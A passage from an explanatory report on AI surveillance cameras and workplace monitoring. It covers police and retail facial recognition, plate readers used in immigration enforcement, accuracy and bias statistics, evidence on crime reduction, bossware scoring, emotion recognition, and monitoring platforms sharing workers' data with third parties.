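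| Immigration Enforcement | Deletes biometrics at once if there is no alert, and alert data within 24 hours | A police officer, then immigration officers |
| North Tyneside Council | No period reported | The council, which has a data-sharing arrangement with local police |
| Preston Council | No period reported | The council; Lancashire Police can also watch live feeds during an investigation |

The Metropolitan Police has promised to delete the data of people who are not wanted, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Deletion addresses the worry that police are building up a record of everyone's movements, but not the objection that they have already checked everyone's identity.

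### Shops and their shared lists

A shop that uses facial recognition usually wants to keep out people it suspects of theft or of threatening staff. Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist service for retailers. When staff believe someone has committed an offence, they submit a report with a picture from the shop's cameras. The suspect does not need to have been convicted, or even arrested. Facewatch can share the suspect's watchlist entry with other shops in the area, so an accusation in one shop may set off an alert in another, where staff decide what to do.

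Shops can also put people on watchlists for conduct that isn't a crime. Page, a law lecturer writing on the legal blog Inforrm, explains that retailers justify the processing as preventing and detecting "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. The Information Commissioner's Office has found some users of facial recognition using it to remove people who had broken the rules of the premises, and some retailers admit to listing "troublemakers". Police, by contrast, may use facial recognition only for law enforcement purposes. Page proposes holding shops to the same purposes in any place open to the public. He expects this to have little effect on most retailers, since they already justify their systems on grounds of safety and theft.

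Getting off a watchlist is harder than getting onto one. No independent body checks the entries. A person can ask the shop or the watchlist company for a copy of their data, object to the entry or ask for its deletion, and complain to the Information Commissioner's Office if that fails. But first they have to know that the list exists and who runs it. A customer of Home Bargains in Greater Manchester told the BBC in 2025 that staff had made her leave two branches without explaining why. She eventually learned that an entry accused her of stealing about £10 of toilet roll, which she had paid for.

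The software had recognised the right woman, and the mistake was putting her on the list. Checking the evidence before the shop uploaded her picture might have helped her, but a better camera or a higher match threshold would not have. Staff can also make mistakes after an alert. Liberty Investigates noted that a Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused its use of the technology in August 2026 after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting there.

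### Number plates in the United States

Flock Safety, an American company, sells plate-reading cameras to police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations. The software records the plate and features such as the vehicle's make, colour and any roof rack, so an officer can search for a vehicle without knowing its plate number. Flock normally deletes the data after 30 days.

Towns usually buy the cameras to solve car thefts, burglaries and similar crimes. The network is useful to police because departments can share access to their cameras, so an officer in one state may be able to search for a car in another. Officers have to log a reason for each search.

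Those logs supplied much of the evidence about immigration enforcement. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media published an analysis of records from the police in Danville, Illinois. It found more than 4,000 searches that local and state officers across the country had run for federal agencies, or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had no contract with Flock for this, but its agents could ask local officers to run searches for them. In August Flock acknowledged that it had also run pilot programmes with federal agencies, including the border agency, and said it had paused them.

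Flock's customers own their data and choose whom to share it with, as the company says in its defence, but sharing weakens each town's control. A town that refuses to help ICE may still share its camera data with a department 500 miles away that does help. The town would then have to either trust every officer in that department to give an honest reason for each search or stop sharing.

Some local governments have decided against using AI cameras. In October 2026, the executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying them, according to a local radio report listed by Crow's Nest. Police in Plymouth unplugged theirs after the council voted to end the contract, according to a Verge article linked by Crow's Nest.

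### Phone apps, scraped photographs and doorbells

American immigration agents can also identify people by pointing a phone at them. ICE's app, Mobile Fortify, compares a photograph taken on the street with government images, including those that border officers collect from travellers. 404 Media reported in 2025 that the collection held about 200 million images. According to a government document the site obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government may keep the photograph for 15 years even if the person is a US citizen. The South Wales police app, by contrast, does not keep the photograph.

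Clearview AI, a company based in New York, built its database by copying pictures of faces from social media, news sites and other public web pages, without asking the people in them. The company says it has tens of billions of these pictures. An investigator uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which may show a name, an employer or friends. Unlike a police custody database, Clearview's may include anyone whose picture is on a public web page, even if someone else posted it. It can therefore find a suspect or a victim with no police record, but it also exposes a very large number of people to searches. ICE is among its customers.

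Police can also get footage from doorbell cameras on private homes. Ring, which Amazon owns, lets participating police forces post a request in its app for video from a certain area and time. Each owner decides whether to send any, although a court order can still compel disclosure, and passers-by have no say in whether footage of them is shared. The requests do not give police a live feed. In October 2025 Ring and Flock announced a partnership that would have let police send these requests through Flock's software. They cancelled it in February 2026, before it had started, after a Super Bowl advertisement about using neighbourhood cameras to find a lost dog set off a public backlash.

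## How accurate are AI cameras, and do they reduce crime?

Police forces usually measure false alerts as a share of faces scanned, while critics measure them as a share of all alerts. The same deployment can look almost perfect by the first measure and mediocre by the second.

Cambridgeshire Police used live facial recognition in two six-hour operations in Peterborough, England, in May and June 2026. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) reports that the cameras scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of just under 600 people and raised ten alerts, of which officers confirmed nine. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) gives the same number of faces in round numbers. The police recorded no confirmed false alerts, so they apparently never settled whether the tenth alert was right.

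If it was wrong, that one false alert is about 0.002 per cent of the faces but 10 per cent of the alerts. The rate per face is useful to a passer-by who wonders how likely the police are to stop her by mistake, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that he is about to stop the wrong person.

### When few wanted people walk past

The rate per alert depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, which has nothing to do with the quality of the software. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, d the share of those people that the system catches, and f the rate of false alerts among everyone else. Then:

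share of alerts that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

At Peterborough's rate of one false alert in 56,534 faces, a million passers-by would set off about 18 false alerts, however many wanted people are among them.

| Wanted people per million passers-by | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 18 | 15% |
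| 10 | 10 | 18 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 95% |

So if only one person in 100,000 were on the watchlist, about 64 per cent of alerts would be false, with the same software and the same error rate per face. If the system caught only nine of the ten wanted people, the figure would be about 66 per cent. (A single false alert is a tiny sample, so Peterborough's true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.)

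How often cameras raise alerts varies widely between deployments. Hertfordshire Police list four deployments between December 2025 and May 2026 that scanned about 140,000 faces in total and raised one alert. Alerts are far more common in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or 0.0003 per cent of faces. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) puts false alerts at 0.6 per cent of all alerts in 2025 and reports that 46 per cent of alerts led to an arrest. With 962 arrests in the year to September, that arrest rate implies roughly 2,100 alerts, or one for every 1,500 faces.

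London's share of false alerts is therefore low partly because of its long watchlist and where police put the cameras. As police forces start using the technology in quieter towns, a larger share of their alerts will probably be false, even if the software stays the same.

False alert counts also depend on how police record unconfirmed alerts. According to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), cameras in Manchester city centre scanned 40,766 faces on 12 December 2025 and raised 15 alerts. The force recorded 13 as true and confirmed and two as true but unconfirmed, which gave it a false alert rate of zero. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13 per cent of alerts were false.

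Police in Western Australia have had a similar argument over denominators. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, a five-month trial produced 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. The police divided nine by the 1,380,882 faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065 per cent, a calculation that Civil Liberties Australia disputes. The police also say the alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and ten people who needed a welfare check. If none of those people were also among the arrests, about 3 per cent of these alerts were incorrect, which is still low. All nine incorrect alerts led to an interaction with police, but none led to an arrest.

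### Tests with volunteers

Deployment records do not show missed matches, so testers measure those with volunteers.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the most recent public test of a British police system. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from the summer of 2022 of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among ordinary shoppers. Testers replayed the video through the Corsight software with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist to measure how often it recognised them. They then removed those photographs, leaving about 180,000 police custody pictures on the list, so any alert on a volunteer had to be false.

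At a match threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89 per cent of the times they passed the camera. The laboratory estimates one false alert per 5,700 passes with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. Raising the threshold to 63 eliminated false alerts in the test but lowered the recognition rate to 83 per cent.

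The figure of 1 in 57,000 rests on less evidence than its precision suggests. In nearly 4,000 passes against the full list of 180,000 pictures, the software made seven false alerts, and the laboratory divided that rate by 100 to estimate the rate for a list a hundredth of the size. The division is reasonable, but three people set off all seven alerts, and the group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Some people are therefore more likely to set off false alerts than others, and someone who happens to resemble a person on the watchlist may do so nearly every time she passes the cameras.

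The 89 per cent figure probably also overstates how accurate the system would be in ordinary use. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a police picture may be years old. The weather was sunny, and the testers had asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even under these conditions, the recognition rate ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

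The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software by running algorithms that developers submit on large collections of photographs. Companies advertise their results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August when it announced "top performance" in the latest test of database searches. These tests are good for comparing products under identical conditions, but results on still photographs are weak evidence of how well the software will work with a camera above a crowded pavement. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person depends strongly on image quality.

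### Differences by ethnicity, sex and age

The Corsight test measured two kinds of difference between groups. One is how often the software recognises people who are on the list, and the other is how often it mistakes people for someone else. These are its results with the full list of 180,000 pictures, which is about ten times as long as London's watchlists:

| Group | Recognised correctly, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 50 | False alerts, threshold 40 |
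| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 89% | 0% | 0% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 92% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| Black women | 88% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 94% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| White women | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
| White men | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |

At the lowest threshold, the software wrongly matched Black women to someone on the watchlist about 40 times as often as white women. The watchlist contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, so the gap was not caused by a larger number of Black faces on the list. The gap could be even wider on a real watchlist with a disproportionate number of Black people.

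Age also affected the false alert rate, which at a threshold of 40 was 5.54 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and under 1 per cent for those over 41. Differences in correct recognition by age and sex were small enough to be due to chance.

The laboratory calls a system "equitable" if any statistically significant difference between groups has no real consequence for the people affected. Its benchmark was the College of Policing's expectation of no more than one false alert per 1,000 people. With 18,000 images and a threshold of 50, there would be about one false alert per 375 Black women, so the system failed at that setting, but it passed at a threshold of 55.

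That pass needs careful reading because the estimated false alert rate for Black women at a threshold of 55 is still about one per 1,200, close to the limit, while no white volunteer set off a false alert. The difference was not statistically significant because only three people had false alerts, and a test with so few errors can easily miss a real difference. A police force that uses this software has good reason to set the threshold above 60, even though it will miss a few more wanted people.

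Essex Police paused their facial recognition cameras, which use Corsight software, after University of Cambridge researchers studied the system. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the software was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than others, and men than women. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, pointed out that a Black offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught than a white one. The study also found that four of the six people the software misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. A result like that would occur by chance roughly one time in 25.

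Essex Police (2026) read the evidence more favourably, stressing that the National Physical Laboratory found no significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65. But the force did not have that result when it first chose its settings. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, campaigners noticed that Essex had justified a threshold of "0.6 or above" with a test of NEC's software, a different product used by police in London and South Wales. Scores from different systems are not comparable, so the force had no sound basis for that threshold, even if it later proved acceptable.

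The BBC reported that eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts in London were Black. The force replied that this was "a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. But even if four in ten of the people who passed the cameras were Black, about three times the Black share of London's population, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, though the calculation doesn't prove that the software is at fault, because the make-up of the watchlist also matters.

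Retrospective searches have shown a larger problem. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec algorithm that every British force uses to search the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong candidate 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards". According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the department plans a new national matching service with an algorithm from Idemia, which the laboratory has also tested.

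In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while rates of missed matches differed much less. The software has improved a lot since then, but the 2026 British test still found larger gaps in false alerts than in missed matches.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. The real number may be higher, because police do not always tell defendants they used face recognition.

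Porcha Woodruff's case is fairly typical. In 2023, Detroit police were looking for a woman involved in a carjacking. They ran a facial recognition search on a face from petrol station footage, and it returned an old police photograph of Woodruff. They put the photograph in a set of six, and the victim picked her out. Officers arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours, even though the woman in the footage was visibly not pregnant.

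The software returned the wrong person, as any search of a large database sometimes will. The police then made a more serious mistake by treating the victim's choice as independent confirmation. A face search picks the people in a large collection who look most like the suspect. A witness who then sees one of those lookalikes among five less similar faces will tend to choose the lookalike, so the second identification repeats the first one's mistake. Checking where Woodruff had been, or comparing her with the footage, would have provided separate evidence.

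The Metropolitan Police say that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert from live facial recognition. This is plausible, because an officer in the street can ask for identification within minutes. Four of the ten people in the force's 2024–25 false alerts were never stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. After a retrospective search, however, police may spend weeks building a case against the wrong person before meeting them.

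False matches in shops can also cause harm without an arrest. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and its staff confronted or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, after false matches. False matches were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

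### Do arrests mean less crime?

The Metropolitan Police say that live facial recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and that more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* divides the total into 549 people wanted by the courts, 347 wanted by the force and 85 others. Those figures add up to 981, so some people probably fall into two categories.

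These arrests matter because they enforce court warrants, and some of the people had avoided arrest for years. The force also says the tool is "helping to reduce crime in the capital", but the number of arrests cannot show that. Some of those people would have been caught later anyway, and others may not have been about to commit another crime. *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026) quotes a police inspector who said that the first day's two arrests in Peterborough were of people who had missed court dates, one over a theft and the other over shoplifting.

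The Metropolitan Police's best evidence on crime levels comes from the Croydon pilot, where crime fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same six months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. But the force gave no figures for a similar area without the cameras, where crime may also have fallen. Police had also chosen Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls somewhat without any intervention.

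The cameras were also off nearly all the time. The force made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, so the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or a little over 2 per cent of the period. They could still have reduced crime if the arrests removed a few very active offenders, or if the operations deterred others even when the cameras were off. But that would be a large effect for 100 hours of use, and we can't tell from these figures whether it happened.

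A convincing test would be fairly simple to design. The force could list 40 similar hotspots and randomly choose 20 for live facial recognition. The other 20 would get the same number of officers for the same hours, without the cameras. Researchers would then compare crime in both groups for several months, including on nearby streets in case offenders had moved there. To find out how many arrests the cameras add, the force could also give an ordinary warrants team the same staff hours and compare the number of arrests.

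British police have had many opportunities to evaluate facial recognition. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’* describes ten "operational" trials in London between 2016 and 2019 and 69 in South Wales between 2017 and 2020. Police used them to look for people who were actually wanted, and the researchers question whether "trial" was the right word. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police promised to evaluate the pilot's effectiveness, but the results they later released compared crime only with its level a year earlier.

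The Home Office has been more careful. In its options assessment, it expects more arrests to reduce crime but puts no value on the benefit. It also passes on two police estimates. The Metropolitan Police think that staff costs per arrest are up to 25 per cent lower with live facial recognition than with traditional tactics, and South Wales Police say that retrospective searches cut the time to identify someone from an average of 14 days to minutes. The South Wales estimate is easy to believe, since searching photographs by hand is slow. The London estimate is harder to check because, according to Garbett (2026) in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, the force still does not disclose the true cost of its deployments.

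### Studies with a comparison group

There is much better evidence on whether ordinary cameras reduce crime. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades that compared areas with cameras to areas without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in the areas with cameras relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, and the review found no significant reduction in violent crime. Cameras that someone actively watched worked better than cameras that only recorded.

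That last result is the best argument for expecting AI to help, because software can watch every screen at once, but it is only an argument by analogy. The people watching the cameras in the review could judge a situation and send a patrol. Software that raises many false alerts might waste patrols' time.

There is little controlled evidence on face recognition. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found lower rates of serious violence and homicide after police adopted the technology. This is more informative than a before-and-after figure from one high street. But the cities chose when to adopt it, and they may have changed their policing in other ways around the same time. The study is also limited as evidence about live cameras, since American police mostly search stored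 images.

Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned crime hotspots in two neighbouring parts of Virginia to patrols with number-plate readers or to normal policing, and found that the readers did not reduce crime, including car crime. The experiment used a small number of patrol cars for a short time, long before today's networks of fixed cameras. It therefore does not show whether those networks deter crime or help to solve it, and solving crimes is the main reason police buy them.

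### The French trial of event detection

France has tested software that analyses camera footage for events without identifying people. A law of May 2023, passed for the 2024 Paris Olympics, allowed police and transport operators to use it at large sporting, cultural and festive gatherings until 31 March 2025. The law prohibited facial recognition and other biometric identification. It allowed the software only to alert an operator, not to trigger a decision by itself or automatically link its results to other databases.

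A government decree limited the software to eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people who had fallen, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people entering closed areas, overcrowding, and sudden crowd movements.

An official committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, evaluated the trial and found that performance varied widely with the task, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software was best at detecting people who entered a closed area or went the wrong way, especially in the Paris metro. Results on overcrowding were mixed, partly because the software struggled to count people in very dense crowds. It was poor at detecting falls, fires and abandoned objects. On the national railway, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 per cent were false. Only 21 of the 270 were useful to staff.

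This pattern makes sense. Someone can draw the boundary of a closed area on the screen, and any person inside it is worth an alert. But stations are full of bags, and an abandoned one looks the same as one whose owner is standing a few steps away.

The committee assessed detection and usefulness to operators, so its findings do not show whether the cameras prevented any crime. Parliament nevertheless voted in 2025 to extend the trial until March 2027 as part of a transport security law. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension that April because it was not closely enough related to the original bill. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps.

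## How do employers monitor workers, and where does the data go?

Workplace monitoring systems mostly record and evaluate what workers do. Employers seldom need face recognition to identify workers, because they have already logged in, swiped a badge or picked up a numbered scanner.

### Computers, messages and badges

Monitoring software on an office computer runs in the background and logs which program or website is open, for how long, and how often the worker uses the keyboard or mouse. Many products also take screenshots every few minutes. A keylogger records which keys the worker presses, so it can capture passwords and private messages. Hubstaff, which sells monitoring software, says it measures only how much people use the mouse and keyboard and never logs keystrokes or reads email. Counting keypresses is much less intrusive than recording them, but it gives the employer less information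 about the work.

Employers monitor messages partly for security. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) lists email scanning for phishing and harassment, filters that block file-sharing sites, and software that analyses how each user normally behaves. Such software might flag an accountant's login if it is used to download 4,000 files at two in the morning. Someone may have stolen her password, so the employer has a good reason to keep logs. But the same logs show when she starts and stops work each day, and a manager may later want to use them to check her hours.

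Supervisors in call centres used to listen in on a small sample of calls. Speech recognition can now transcribe every call, and software checks whether the employee followed the script or interrupted the customer.

Badge readers record when people enter a building, which lets employers enforce office attendance rules. Phone apps can record where a cleaner or a care worker is throughout a shift, and sometimes after it.

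### Warehouses, vans and restaurants

A warehouse worker's handheld scanner records the item, place and time of each scan. From these records, her employer can calculate how many items she scans per hour and how much time passes between scans. Someone who scans 300 items an hour averages one every 12 seconds, so a nine-minute gap is easy to spot. Amazon calls long gaps "time off task". Gurley (2022), in *Internal Documents Show Amazon's Dystopian System for Tracking Workers Every Minute of Their Shifts*, published the rules then in force at a New York warehouse. A worker could get a written warning for 30 minutes off task in a day, and could be fired for 120 minutes in one day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year.

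The scanner data alone cannot distinguish a worker who is chatting from one whose conveyor belt has stopped, so someone has to ask her. France's data protection regulator fined Amazon in 2023 over similar measurements. Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* that software can also add up minor infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, until there are enough to justify discipline. They work for a group that campaigns for workers' rights, but their point follows from how the records work, since a database retains a slow ten minutes that a supervisor would forget.

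Delivery vans increasingly have cameras that face both the road and the driver. The software checks for things like a phone in the driver's hand, a missing seat belt or too short a distance to the car in front. In a 2021 investigation, Gurley interviewed Amazon delivery drivers who said the cameras had penalised them when another car cut in front or when they glanced at a side mirror. If so, when a driver was cut off, the system measured the distance correctly but wrongly classified the driver as tailgating.

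Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, checks whether staff say "please" and "thank you" and alerts them when a soda fountain is running low, according to Knowable Magazine. Software can detect polite words fairly easily, but they are a poor measure of friendliness. A cashier who warmly wishes a customer a lovely evening may do worse on this check than one who mumbles "thank you".

### From keystrokes to a warning

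Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company works from home for eight hours, not counting lunch. Her employer's monitoring software counts a minute as active if she presses a key or moves the mouse during it. The numbers are invented, but the method is typical.

| What she does | Minutes | Active minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes routine claims | 180 | 162 |
| Reads a long medical report on a disputed claim | 60 | 12 |
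| Phones a widow about her husband's life insurance | 45 | 9 |
| Coaches a new colleague by phone | 60 | 0 |
| Works through the disputed claim on paper | 45 | 3 |
| Writes the decision | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 480 | 258 |

Her activity rate is 258 / 480, or 54 per cent. The employer has also given the software a list of approved programs. She spent 30 of her active minutes on a hospital's website, which isn't on the list, so the approved share of her active time is 228 / 258, or 88 per cent. The software combines the two:

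score = 0.7 × activity rate + 0.3 × approved share

That gives her a score of 64 for a day in which she did the hardest work on the team. A colleague who processes routine claims all day, at the same pace, gets 93. The company's target is 75, and after three low days in a fortnight the software alerts her manager, who supervises 40 people and sees a red number next to her name. She can explain if he asks what she was doing, but if he doesn't have time to ask, she may get a warning and lose her bonus because of that score.

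The score is wrong because the software counts a minute without typing as a minute without work. It also depends on weights that somebody simply chose. With weights of 0.3 for activity and 0.7 for approved programs, the same day would score 78 and nobody would contact her.

A cheap device that jiggles the mouse would score higher than she does under either formula. Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed more than a dozen employees in 2024 after an investigation into simulated keyboard activity.

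Real scores have failed in the same way. Kantor and Sundaram (2022) reported in *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* that software at UnitedHealth, an American health company, marked social workers as idle while they counselled patients in drug treatment centres, because they weren't typing. A hospice in Minnesota gave its chaplains points. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point and a phone call to grieving relatives a quarter of a point, so a chaplain who stayed longer with a frightened person fell behind.

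Employers can fairly assess routine work such as data entry by counting finished claims and checking a sample for mistakes, which requires less surveillance than logging every minute. Hubstaff itself advises customers to consider context and look at what people produce as well as individual tasks.

### Can software read feelings?

Emotion recognition software infers feelings or intentions from a person's face, voice, body or physiological signals. An employer might use it to flag an irritated call-centre worker or to judge whether a job applicant seems enthusiastic. Like aggression detectors, it usually learns from examples labelled by people, who may not know what the person in each example felt.

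That matters because feelings and expressions do not match closely. Many emotion recognition products use the categories of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the 1960s onwards that a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, have facial expressions that people recognise across cultures.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 studies and found the link between facial expressions and emotions too weak to infer what someone feels from their face. In those studies, people scowled only about 30 per cent of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, so a scowl is not reliable evidence that a worker is angry.

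Suppose a worker is angry 5 per cent of the time, and scowls in 30 per cent of her angry moments and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 moments, she scowls 15 times when she is angry and 95 times when she is not. Software that detected every scowl and reported each one as anger would be wrong in 86 per cent of its reports. A sharper camera would not reduce these errors, because the software already detects the scowls correctly.

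However, serious evidence suggests that facial expressions are not arbitrary or purely local. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to analyse about 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world. But the study matched expressions with situations, not with what each person felt, and the network had learned from human ratings. Even a real pattern across millions of videos can be far too weak a basis for judging one employee.

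Inferring emotion from voices raises a similar problem. Pitch, loudness and speed are better indicators of how worked up a speaker is than of whether the feeling is pleasant, so software that ignores the words can confuse delight with fury. Newer models that also analyse the words and the situation may do better, but to show this, a seller would have to compare the results with workers' own reports of their feelings rather than with labellers' opinions.

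Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, even when she controlled for how much they were smiling.

Detecting drowsiness is more defensible than inferring emotions. A driver's eyelids close for longer as she falls asleep, and a camera can measure this without inferring what she feels. The dispute is about claims such as "this cashier is resentful", and on present evidence no employer should discipline anyone on that basis.

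### How common is monitoring?

The American Psychological Association surveyed 2,515 employed adults in the United States in April 2023, and 51 per cent said they knew their employer used technology to monitor them at work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. About 37 per cent said their employer digitally tracked their working hours, and 36 per cent said it tracked when they entered and left the workplace.

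Workers who only use an electronic time clock can answer "yes" to the European question about hours, and neither survey shows that half of all workers have keyloggers on their laptops. But both surveys miss monitoring that workers do not know about. Companies that sell monitoring or privacy software often publish higher figures, but they benefit when customers are alarmed about monitoring or think that every competitor does it.

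*Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report by the UC Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour organisations, looks more closely at individual workplaces. It draws on first-hand accounts from 25 California workers in jobs that include health care, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning and hospitality (Lansing 2026, *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*). The report names dozens of platforms and covers GPS trackers, microphones, wearable devices and software that collects biometric data such as eye movements or voice characteristics. Some systems keep collecting data outside working hours.

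Several of the accounts concern what happens after a system makes a judgment. Víctor Sánchez, who runs one of the organisations in the coalition, told Lansing that some workers had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to. He found the secret tracking of workers' emotions among the most frightening discoveries. The coalition wants employers, not algorithms, to make decisions about workers, and wants workers to have a right to appeal and to see and correct their data. (California passed laws on some of these practices in 2026.)

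The twenty-five accounts Lansing draws on can show that a monitoring practice exists and what it is like to work under it, which yes-or-no surveys do badly. A problem they describe can be serious even if it is rare, such as when a worker can't find anyone to hear her appeal. But they can't establish Lansing's conclusion that bossware is widespread across industries, especially since organisations that campaign on the issue gathered the accounts.

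The research director of Coworker, an American non-profit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that more intrusive kinds of data collection are often tested first on workers with the least power in the labour market (Fortune, 2026). California's warehouses are an example. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center at the University of California, Riverside, found that AI monitoring especially affects transport and logistics workers in the state.

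### What nine monitoring platforms sent to other companies

An employer that buys monitoring software usually sends its workers' data to the software company, which may then share it with others. *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested how widely nine platforms share this data: Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work.

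The researchers signed up with each platform as an employer, set up its service, and then logged in as a worker. They used HTTP Toolkit, a program that intercepts the messages an app or web page sends over the internet, to see what each platform sent and to whom, so they did not have to rely on its privacy policy.

All nine platforms sent identifying data, such as names, email addresses and employers, to third parties. The researchers counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. An email address is especially useful to such companies because people use the same one for many accounts, so a data broker can link it to a home address or phone number.

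The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each platform contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Only two of the nine platforms named any recipients in their public policies, and Kaplan and colleagues found that both lists were incomplete.

Three platforms could track a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background and possibly after she had clocked out. Three could also require access to her phone's motion sensors before she could clock in.

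Of the 121 instances, 76 involved the manager's account and 45 the ordinary worker's. One company can own several domains, as Google does with google.com and googletagmanager.com, and some recipients provide routine services, such as Stripe, which processes payments. Northeastern University announced that the platforms share data with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, but 145 domains are too few to support that claim.

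In response to the researchers, Deputy's technology chief said that the company shares only the minimum necessary data with trusted vendors, and that the vast majority of it does not identify anyone (Northeastern Global News, *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook*, 2026). A Time Doctor spokesperson later said that the company does not share activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertising platforms or data brokers, according to TechYes. She described the recipients of its data as standard marketing tools and documented subcontractors.

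Time Doctor's denial and the test results could both be true. The researchers found names, email addresses and online activity in the traffic, but do not report that anyone received screenshots. They could not observe what the recipients did with the data. Still, "standard marketing tools" is an odd defence, because a worker who has to open the page to record her hours can't avoid its trackers by leaving, as a shopper could on a retail website.

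### Meta's plan to learn from its own staff

In April 2026, Meta began collecting its US employees' computer activity to train AI. Its program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their work computers and took occasional snapshots of their screens.

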